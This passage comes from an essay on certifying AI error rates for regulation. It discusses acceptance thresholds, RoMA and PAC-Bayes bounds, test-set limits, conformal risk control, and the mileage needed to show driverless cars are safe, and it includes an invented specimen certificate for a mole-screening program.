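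It is also unclear which human the program should match. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the program should be compared with an average doctor or the best one, and whether it has to outperform the doctor on every measure. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted screening systems to outperform the average specialist, and about a fifth of the dermatologists wanted them to outperform the best one.

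**Existing practice** gives a very different number. The dermatologists in the study had tissue taken from every lesion, including those they thought were probably harmless, so current practice misses no melanomas in this group, apart from pathologists' mistakes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no riskier than existing ones. Applied to missed melanomas alone, this principle would require a miss rate of zero, which no test could certify. It would also let a poor program through where current care is poor.

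Some industries use absolute limits instead. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, it can consider what further safety would cost.

**A risk budget.** An authority can fix the total risk and divide it among the conditions in which failures occur. *Bounding the Black Box* writes the total as

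$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_{i} \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a condition and $\omega_i$ is how often it occurs. If 90% of melanoma photographs are sharp and 10% are blurred, a total miss rate of 5% could allow 4% on the sharp ones and 14% on the blurred ones. The budget helps engineers decide what to improve, but someone still has to choose the 5%.

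*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes and that, until they do, developers should set and document their own level and consult the public.

Whether people want AI to make fewer errors than humans may depend on how they are asked. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed the staff of a Danish radiology department after a program that assesses knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were also much more forgiving of radiologists than of AI. But in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease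 to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked whole scenarios, and the error rate mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision.

Ranking seems the better method for setting a threshold, because it makes people consider the drawbacks of a stricter standard for machines. A hospital that adopted the Danish figures would reject a program that is wrong in 8% of cases and keep a doctor who is wrong in 11%. There can still be good reasons for a stricter standard. Two of the Swedish women mentioned, for example, that a faulty program repeats its mistakes systematically.

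An authority could combine all of these methods. It could use data on doctors and current practice to work out what each threshold would mean for patients, then hold a public consultation to compare a few realistic options. It would have to publish the threshold and the reasons for it before the test.

### Passing and expiring

The confidence level is also a value judgement, because it determines how often a program that is worse than the threshold can pass by luck. A simple rule is to approve the program only if the upper limit is below the threshold. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* suggests a third result, further review, for cases where the threshold falls inside the confidence interval. Its example is a system with a compliance score of 0.808, where higher is better, and a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The system passes if the threshold is 0.75 but goes to further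 review if the threshold is 0.80. For the mole program, the reviewers could ask for more test patients.

A certificate should lapse when the software or the operational domain changes. It also needs an expiry date, because some changes, such as the ageing of a camera, can be too gradual for a hospital to notice.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes building these decisions into the approval of high-risk AI. In the first stage, a competent authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure probability and a domain of variations the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts the accidents that still happen below it. In the second stage, the developer uses two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to compute an upper bound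 on the failure rate. The system passes only if this bound does not exceed the acceptable probability. It needs a new certificate after any material update or change of domain.

The tools don't need access to the model's parameters, so an outside body could repeat the test. Levy and Perl argue that this would give regulators a claim they could disprove, whereas the AI Act now mostly requires documents.

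### How RoMA and gRoMA work

In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) start with one picture. Their tool makes many copies of it, typically 1,000, and changes each by small random amounts up to an agreed size. For each copy, the network gives every possible label a confidence score, and the tool records the highest score among labels other than the original. The copy counts as a failure if that score exceeds a cut-off, such as 60%.

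Failures can be so rare that none appears among 1,000 copies. RoMA therefore fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the recorded scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above the cut-off. In the paper's example, the scores of 10,000 altered copies have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The cut-off of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%.

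This works only if the scores really follow a bell curve. RoMA checks them with the Anderson-Darling test, which pays particular attention to the extremes. If they fail, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score $x$ with

$$\frac{x^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda},$$

or with $\ln x$ when $\lambda = 0$, and chooses $\lambda$ to make the scores as close to normal as possible. If they fail again, RoMA gives no result. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 had normally distributed scores to begin with. With the transformation, RoMA produced an answer in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90.48% in another.

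gRoMA extends the method from one picture to a whole category, such as cats. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, draw a sample of pictures from the category and discard those that the network gets wrong. They run RoMA on each of the others, average the scores, and use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how far the average might be from the true value.

### Stability and error

gRoMA discards the pictures that the network gets wrong, so it leaves out the errors that a generalisation certificate is meant to count. The network in the gRoMA experiment had a test accuracy of 93.7% and misclassified about 6% of new pictures. Its robustness scores, which ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, mean that small changes rarely upset a correct answer. If the mole program reliably missed a certain kind of melanoma, gRoMA would discard every example of it.

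RoMA's cut-off can hide further mistakes. In the example that RoMA scored at 95.91%, the strongest rival label scored 0.499 on average. The scores of all labels normally add up to 1, so a rival that scores above 0.5 must have beaten the original label. This happened in about half of the altered copies, but RoMA counted only the 4% with a rival above 0.6 as failures. Levy and Katz justify the cut-off by assuming that a safety-critical system will warn its operator when its confidence is low. A certificate that relied on this assumption would have to show that the warning works.

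The error margin is also less reliable than it looks. Hoeffding's inequality needs a range that is certain to contain every value, which for robustness scores is 0 to 100%. The gRoMA experiment used a narrower range of five standard deviations on either side, calculated from the scores themselves, and reported that its results were very likely within 5 percentage points of the truth. With the full range, 100 pictures per category give a margin of about 12 points at 95% confidence.

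Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact method that divides up the whole space of possible inputs. The exact method finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks:

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

The estimates are close, and RoMA took only about eight minutes for each. But four of the six are too low, and for a safety limit an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The exact method didn't finish on five networks from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, so the accuracy of RoMA's figures for those is unknown.

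RoMA also did well in a test where its main assumption failed. The researchers added typing errors to film reviews and measured how often a language model still judged the sentiment correctly. The scores were not normally distributed, even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate from a sample was 94.44%, and an exhaustive check gave 94.61%. Levy and Perl accept that such an estimate carries no formal guarantee, and suggest either narrowing the domain until the scores are normally distributed or checking every input. Narrowing could leave out the conditions that matter most to users, though Levy and Perl would require the certificate to flag the uncertified parts of the domain.

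Their main example is an emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. They divide the risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and describe how a developer would run gRoMA. They report no measurements, so the example shows how the procedure would work but not whether any braking system could pass. The example also compares a failure rate per altered picture with a limit per hour, although a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour.

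The validation offers little support for a limit that small. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as one in a billion. On a bell curve, one in a billion lies about six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 scores is typically a little over three above it. Using RoMA for this limit would mean assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the highest recorded score, and counting failures directly would take billions of cases.

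The first stage of the proposal is much stronger than the second. A public threshold, fixed in advance by someone other than the developer, would fill the largest gap in Article 9 of the AI Act. For the second stage, a regulator could use a test-set bound, which limits the error rate using results on fresh cases. It counts every wrong answer and doesn't assume a normal distribution. RoMA could still be a useful extra test of whether scratches or glare cause errors.

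### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for the mole program. The program and its results are invented, but the upper limits are exact binomial limits for those results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **System** | Mole program, version 4.1.0, with a removal cut-off of 0.08. It is a single fixed network, tested on the same software and computers that the hospitals use. |
| **Use** | Advises dermatologists whether to remove a suspicious mole now or check it again in three months. |
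| **Operational domain** | Adults with skin types I to III at eight named hospitals, whose dermatologist has already decided to remove the mole. One named model of skin camera. Excludes palms, soles and genitals. |
| **Test cases** | 1,500 patients, drawn at random from the 6,240 who were eligible between March and August 2026. One mole per patient, chosen at random. The developer had no access to these cases. |
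| **Correct answers** | Three pathologists examined the tissue from each mole without seeing the program's advice, and the majority decided. They all agreed on 1,290 moles (86%). |
| **Errors counted** | Missed melanomas and needless removals, separately. A photograph that the program can't read counts as advice to remove. |
| **Acceptance thresholds** | At most 5% of melanomas missed and at most 45% of harmless moles removed. The national authority published these figures and its reasons in January 2026. |
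| **Missed melanomas** | 15 of 500 (3.0%). Upper limit 4.9%. **Pass.** |
| **Needless removals** | 400 of 1,000 (40.0%). Upper limit 43.1%. **Pass.** |
| **Confidence level** | 97.5% for each limit, and at least 95% for both together. |
| **Assumptions** | The test patients are an independent random sample, and future patients come from the same source. |
| **Not covered** | Error rates for a single hospital or group of patients, deliberately altered photographs, and what dermatologists do with the advice. |
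| **Validity** | From 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027. Lapses earlier if the software, the cut-off or the camera changes, or if a hospital changes how it selects moles for removal. |

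## How tight are the guarantees that can be computed today?

In the specimen certificate, the mole program missed 3.0% of the melanomas, and the upper limit was 4.9%. Its maker could narrow the gap by testing more patients. The objection that generalisation guarantees are too loose to be worth requiring applies much more strongly to limits computed from the training data. For neural networks, those limits are often several times the error rate on new cases, and sometimes so high that they rule nothing out.

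### Why bounds based on model size fail

A classical bound covers every network of a given design, so it has to allow for the worst of them, including one that has memorised its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on random labels and another of the same design on true labels. Neither made any training mistakes, but the first got about 90% of new pictures wrong and the second got 14% wrong. A bound that depends only on the design, the training error and the number of training cases is the same for both networks. It has to be at least about 90% to hold for the first, so it is too loose to be useful for the second.

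The VC dimension, the usual measure of size, is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, explain that a developer therefore needs at least as many training cases as parameters before a bound based on it falls below 100%. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training pictures, a network with only 72 units in its first layer is already too large. They also tried bounds based on the size of the weights instead of their number, but these were vacuous too for networks trained in the ordinary way.

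### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the size of the network with a measure of how far training moved it. Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over networks, called the prior. This is often a bell curve around each parameter's random starting value. Training produces a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, which is often a bell curve around each trained value. The certified system draws a new network from $Q$ for each prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

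$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $S$ is the training sample, $n$ is the number of cases in it, and $\delta$ is the permitted rate of false statements. $\hat R_S(Q)$ is the average training error of networks drawn from $Q$, and $R(Q)$ is their average true error rate. The small kl on the left measures the distance between two error rates $a$ and $b$:

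$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

It is zero when $a$ and $b$ are equal and grows as $b$ rises above $a$. The upper limit is the largest value of $R(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality. A computer can find this value by trial and error.

The large KL is the penalty for learning:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}\right],$$

where $Q(f)$ and $P(f)$ are the probabilities (or probability densities) that the two distributions give to the network $f$. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the bell curves in $P$ and $Q$ are equally wide, a parameter that moves by $d$ standard deviations adds $d^2/2$ nats. In a network with a million parameters, moving each by a tenth of a standard deviation costs 5,000 nats.

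Suppose a developer trains such a network on 60,000 cases, gets a training error of 2%, and wants 95% confidence. The logarithm is 9.2, so the right-hand side is 5,009.2 divided by 60,000, or 0.0835. The largest true error rate that satisfies the inequality is 13.4%. If the same system made 200 errors on 10,000 cases it was not trained on, also 2%, the exact binomial upper limit on its true error rate would be 2.25%.

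Nearly all of the difference comes from the penalty:

| Penalty (nats) | Upper limit with 60,000 training cases and 2% training error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 4.4% |
| 5,000 | 13.4% |
| 20,000 | 34.2% |

When the penalty is zero, the formula is almost the same as the Chernoff bound, a common approximation to the binomial test-set limit. But the penalty is zero only if the network learned nothing from the 60,000 cases.

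### Early results, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed what they believed were the first non-vacuous limits on error for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks on a two-class version of MNIST, then searched around each one for a wide range of parameter values that still gave few training errors. A wide range can lie closer to the prior, which reduces the penalty. The resulting limits were between 16% and 22%, while limits computed from held-out images were about 3%.

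In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full ten-class task to minimise the bound itself. With a prior centred on random starting values, their lowest limit on the error rate was 21.7%, for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. That network got 5.1% of the test pictures wrong, more than five times the 0.9% error of the same design after ordinary training. Giving the penalty less weight during training lowered the test error to 3.1% but raised the limit to 28.2%.

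Training a first network on half of the pictures and centring the prior on it gave far tighter bounds. Only the other half then counts towards $n$, because the prior must not depend on the pictures used to compute the bound. The bound on the convolutional network's error fell to 1.55%, and its test error was 1.04%.

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) kept the prior independent of the data but designed it to favour compressible networks. If a compressed network takes $b$ bits to describe, a prior can give it a probability of about $2^{-b}$, which makes the penalty about $0.69b$ nats. A penalty of 5,000 nats corresponds to a description of about 900 bytes. A million parameters normally take about 4 megabytes, so the developer would have to compress the network more than 4,000-fold, without losing accuracy, to get the 13.4% limit in the example. Such a bound can cover a single fixed network, but it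 applies to the compressed version, so the hospital would have to install that one.

*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) describes Lotfi and colleagues' bounds as tight. It attributes their tightness mainly to the idea that compressible networks generalise well, which the PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't explain.

### Priors learned from half of the data

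The figure of 1.55% is less of a success for guarantees from training data than it looks, because the second half of the pictures in effect served as a test set. The network learned almost nothing from them. The penalty was only a few nats, and the test error was 1.04% both before and after the second round of training.

A developer could therefore stop after the first half and count that network's errors on the second. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two methods in 14 published cases, and the test-set limit was lower in 13 of them. These are five of the cases, at 96.5% confidence:

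| Task | Cases used for the limit | PAC-Bayes limit | Test-set limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 15-layer network | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% |

The comparison is based on published error rates, not new experiments. For MNIST, it assumes that the first network would do as well on the 30,000 remaining training pictures as on the 10,000 test pictures. It also uses a slightly looser formula than the exact binomial one, a choice that favours PAC-Bayes. In most cases the two figures are close, so neither would badly mislead a regulator, but the PAC-Bayes calculation is far more complicated.

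Picard-Weibel and colleagues also proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the tightest error limit any training could achieve depends only on how often networks drawn from the prior have a low training error. This is why a good prior matters so much. They calculated that, with one common version of the bound, certifying an error rate of 1.5% with 60,000 cases requires a prior that gives a probability of at least 5 in a trillion to networks that get fewer than 1.65% of the training cases wrong.

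A program that guesses every digit at random has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{50000}$ of doing that well. Even a prior whose programs all sort the digits perfectly into 20 groups, but then label the groups at random, succeeds only about once in $10^{20}$ draws. The kl form is tighter and would require somewhat less, but it too can give a low limit only if the prior already favours good networks. Deep networks have no natural prior of this kind, so developers often learn one from part of the data, although Lotfi and colleagues got tight limits without doing so.

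### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved the formulas more than the certificates. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, worked on a problem in training. To train a network to minimise its limit, a developer needs to know how the limit changes with each parameter, and the usual approach replaces the exact limit with a simpler formula. Writing $K$ for the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes inequality, they proved that

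$$R(Q) \le \hat R_S(Q) + K + \sqrt{2\hat R_S(Q)K}.$$

In the example with 5,000 nats, this gives 16.1%. The formula that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used for their best results gives 20.5%, and the exact limit is 13.4%. García-Pérez and colleagues also found a way to train directly on the exact limit.

Their best limit on MNIST, with a prior that uses no data, was 31.5%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 31.6% in 2021 with a network of the same shape, so the better formulas barely changed the limit. On CIFAR-10, the best limit was 73.8%, compared with 90% error for random guessing. That limit was for a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters, which misclassified about 59% of its training images and would be too inaccurate to sell even if the limit were exact. For larger networks, the penalty dominated training so much that they stayed at the prior, and the limits were vacuous.

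García-Pérez and colleagues write that the best PAC-Bayes limits for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. They did not use learned priors because, on a task as hard as CIFAR-10, that method becomes equivalent to such a split but adds the complication of the PAC-Bayes calculations.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, take a different approach, based on stability. If replacing a few training cases could hardly change the trained network, the network can't have relied heavily on memorising any of them. Their software follows the whole training run and keeps, for each parameter, a range containing every value it could have reached if someone had replaced up to a chosen number of cases. It then uses these ranges to compute how much the loss on a new case could change.

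A further step extends the result from one training sample to others from the same source. This step multiplies the bound by about 3.9 at the paper's default settings and 95% confidence. The paper tests the method on MNIST, on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and on small classifiers that detect hate speech using the internal representations of language models. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones that are also certain to be valid. One rival estimate that is not certain to be valid repeatedly fell below the true gap.

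This is progress, but the main result limits only the average gap between training loss and true loss, over all the training samples that the developer might have drawn, so it isn't yet a generalisation certificate. A hospital has one network, trained on one sample, and that network's gap could be larger than the average. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a looser bound for a single trained network, and say that such bounds may matter more in practice. The method's bounds also get looser as networks get deeper or train for longer, because the ranges widen at every step.

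### Certificates for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, successive cases aren't independent. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) by freezing the system after training and running it for 100 separate episodes. They did this with five simulated walking robots. They then trained a second network to predict the robot's return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less, and computed a PAC-Bayes bound on the prediction error.

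To tighten the limit, they divided the data into as many as six parts and used the predictor learned from the earlier parts as the prior for the next. On the simulated humanoid, the six-part version gave limits about as tight as simpler versions gave with twice as much data. For well-trained robots, the limits also closely tracked the errors in another 100 test episodes.

These certificates cover how well someone can predict the robot's score. They don't limit how often it falls over, which a factory operator would want to know. A test-set bound could limit the rate of falls using the same kind of data. If the robot had stopped learning and never fell in 100 independent episodes, its true rate of falls per episode would be below 3.0% at 95% confidence. Tasdighi and colleagues tested one learning algorithm in one physics simulator, so neither kind of limit would yet cover a real robot.

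### Letting the system abstain

Held-out data can also help a developer meet a threshold that the system would otherwise miss. The developer lets the system decline the hardest cases and uses the held-out data to set how many it declines.

Conformal prediction, which the MLEAP consortium recommended for aviation, does this by giving a list of possible answers. Suppose the retina program gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. Its maker runs it on 999 fresh photographs, records how far the correct answer's score falls short of 1 for each, and uses the 950th smallest shortfall as a cut-off. For each new patient, the program lists every answer whose shortfall is no larger than the cut-off. If the new photograph comes from the same source, the correct answer's shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 shortfalls, so the list contains the correct answer at least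 95% of the time. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the shortfall with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

This works for a model of any size, with no penalty for learning. When the list contains both "refer" and "no referral", the program has in effect abstained, and a specialist can look at the photograph. But the 5% limit applies to the error rate across all patients. If the program lists both answers for 20% of them, it can't be wrong about those, so every error falls among the other 80%, where the error rate could be as high as 6.25%.

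The guarantee is also an average over all calibration samples the maker might have drawn. With 999 photographs, the true error rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%, and it will be above 5% almost half the time. That isn't enough for an authority that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

Risk control provides that confidence. Suppose the authority accepts an error rate of at most 1% among the patients for whom the program gives an answer. The maker lists several cut-offs in advance, from strict to lenient, and the program answers only when its score for its preferred answer is above the cut-off. The maker then tries them in order on 4,000 fresh photographs, computes the exact binomial limit for each, and stops at the first one that fails. These results are invented, but the limits are correct for them:

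| Minimum score | Patients answered | Errors | Upper limit (95%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,400 | 6 | 0.49% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 15 | 0.77% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 3,400 | 22 | 0.92% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 3,700 | 37 | 1.31% | Fail |

The maker sets the minimum score at 0.90. The program then answers for 85% of patients and sends the other 15% to a specialist. Although the maker looked at several results before choosing, the 95% confidence still holds. The maker could end up with an unacceptable cut-off only by approving the first unacceptable one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

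The certificate would have to state the share of patients for whom the program gives an answer, as well as the error limit. Otherwise a program that answered only the easiest 1% of cases could look better than one that is useful to a clinic. Abstaining doesn't make the program better at assessing eyes, and someone still has to examine the patients left without an answer.

### When training-data bounds are worth computing

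The objection about looseness holds for most limits that use only training data, at least for deep networks. Test-set limits are available for the same networks and don't depend on network size, so the objection doesn't defeat the proposal to require certificates. In the example with 10,000 fresh cases, the limit was a quarter of a percentage point above the observed error rate. Most developers still can't certify a very low error rate, such as one in a million, because they can't collect millions of labelled cases.

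The drawback of test-set limits is that the developer can't train on the cases it sets aside. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, developers typically reserve between 10% and 35% of their data for testing. This hardly matters for a company with a million photographs, but a hospital with 60 patients who have a rare disease may end up with a noticeably worse program.

PAC-Bayes should do best here, because it lets the developer train on every case and still certify the result. Suppose the hospital holds out 20 of the 60 patients and the program makes no errors on them. The upper limit on its error rate is then 13.9% at 95% confidence. A PAC-Bayes bound using all 60 patients, also with no errors, is lower only if the penalty stays below about 3 nats. The penalty might be that small for a simple model with a few parameters and a prior based on good medical knowledge, but it would not be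 for a deep network starting from random values.

In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested how well the method could do with 30 to 60 cases. They created simple classification tasks and used a computer to optimise the prior, the learning method and even the form of the bound for those tasks. Under these very favourable conditions, PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, but the exact binomial limit still gave better guarantees. They also showed that no bound from the standard family of PAC-Bayes theorems reduces to the binomial limit when nothing has been learned, so beating that limit consistently would probably take a new kind of proof. Even with scarce data, a developer should therefore calculate both the PAC-Bayes bound and the binomial limit before assuming that PAC-Bayes will help.

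Training-data bounds also help developers choose between models. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared more than 600 training runs and found that networks with lower bounds tended to make fewer test errors. A developer can therefore use the bound to pick the best settings without a separate validation set. Trying $C$ combinations of settings loosens the bound only slightly, because it adds at most $\ln C$ to the penalty, which is less than 18 nats even for 42 million combinations.

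A developer can also use a test set to choose between candidate programs and still get a valid limit on the error rate, provided all the candidates are fixed before the developer sees the test cases. With 20 candidate versions of the retina program, each version's limit would need to be calculated at 99.75% confidence to keep 95% confidence overall. If the chosen version made 20 errors in 2,000 test cases, its limit would rise from 1.45% to about 1.8%.

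A law could let the developer choose the method, since a valid limit below the threshold is good evidence whichever method produced it. But it should require the developer to name the method before computing the result. If the developer computes two limits at 95% confidence and reports the lower one, the chance of a false certificate can rise to almost 10%. Computing each at 97.5% would bring that chance back to at most 5%.

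## What does an average error rate leave out?

Even a tight limit on an error rate limits only the average. A system with a low average error rate can still cause a disaster, because a test of a few thousand cases will probably contain no disasters. It can also fail half the members of a small group, because good results for everyone else keep the average low. More test data helps with both problems, but nobody can collect enough to rule out the rarest failures.

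### The zero-failure rule

A given limit takes the least data when the system makes no errors in the test. If the true error rate is $d$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent cases without an error is $(1-d)^n$. To show that the rate is below $d$ at confidence $1-a$, the tester needs enough cases to bring this chance down to $a$:

$$(1-d)^n \le a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/a)}{-\ln(1-d)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/a)}{d}.$$

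The approximation works because $-\ln(1-d)$ is almost equal to $d$ when $d$ is small. The logarithm $\ln(1/a)$ is about 3 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more cases, while making the limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality is far more demanding. With no errors, its limit is $\sqrt{\ln(1/a)/(2n)}$, so a limit ten times lower takes a hundred times as many cases:

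| Limit to show at 99% confidence | Failure-free cases, exact rule | Failure-free cases, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

The last row shows the level that aviation sets for catastrophic failures, which Levy and Perl also use for their braking system. The exact rule can't be improved much, because a system with a true error rate of one in a billion would have a 1% chance of getting through 4.6 billion cases without an error. A single error in the test would raise the number of cases needed to about 6.6 billion.

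### Life-critical software

Software engineers found decades ago that testing can take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

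Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as researchers removed its first six faults. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An even chance of a billion hours would require watching it run for a billion hours first. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and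 claims an even chance of a million must, in effect, have believed the claim before the test began.

Other evidence adds less than one might hope. If a company's methods have produced a sufficiently reliable system in all $n$ attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only about 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

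None of this makes the target unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A very low failure rate can be necessary even if no one can demonstrate it in advance, and engineers may already have achieved it.

The American and European guidelines for aircraft software set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that the available methods of estimating them could not be trusted. They rely on good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines from the same period, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower risk must also have separate safety mechanisms. A tester can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence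 by running about 46,000 demands without a failure.

### Driverless miles

Self-driving cars have provided the largest practical test of the rule. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves against American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. These are some of their answers, all at 95% confidence:

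| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row allows for some failures and gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

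Ten years later, one company has almost reached the smaller number. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving business, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to results it published in September, they were involved in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The published rates imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, because the 95% upper limit for three crashes is about 2.9 per 100 million miles and the human rate is about 21.

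Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Even if nobody had died, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate in the RAND report. One death would raise the limit to 1.75. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash falls outside the period and the five cities in Waymo's figures, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a single crash like it can raise the limit by more than half.

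A generalisation certificate would also have to apply to a single version of the software, but Waymo's total combines many. If the newest version had driven 20 million miles without a serious crash, its upper limit would be 15 per 100 million miles, about five times the limit for all versions together. The operational domain is limited too. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Waymo collected these miles on public roads, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to allow the first cars there.

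In reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes, which are more common than deaths. About a million miles would then be enough. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from killing anyone, but counting crashes instead of deaths assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. Waymo's figures support this assumption so far, since its injury crashes fell by 82% and its serious ones by 95%. But the 95% figure is based on only three crashes, and a car that ignored one particular hazard could have few crashes and a high share of deadly ones.

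An average crash rate can miss such a fault. For example, a car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the mistake isn't counted. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars to correct a defect that could make them do this. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the American road safety regulator is now examining whether the correction worked. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the software.

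### Substitutes for billions of cases

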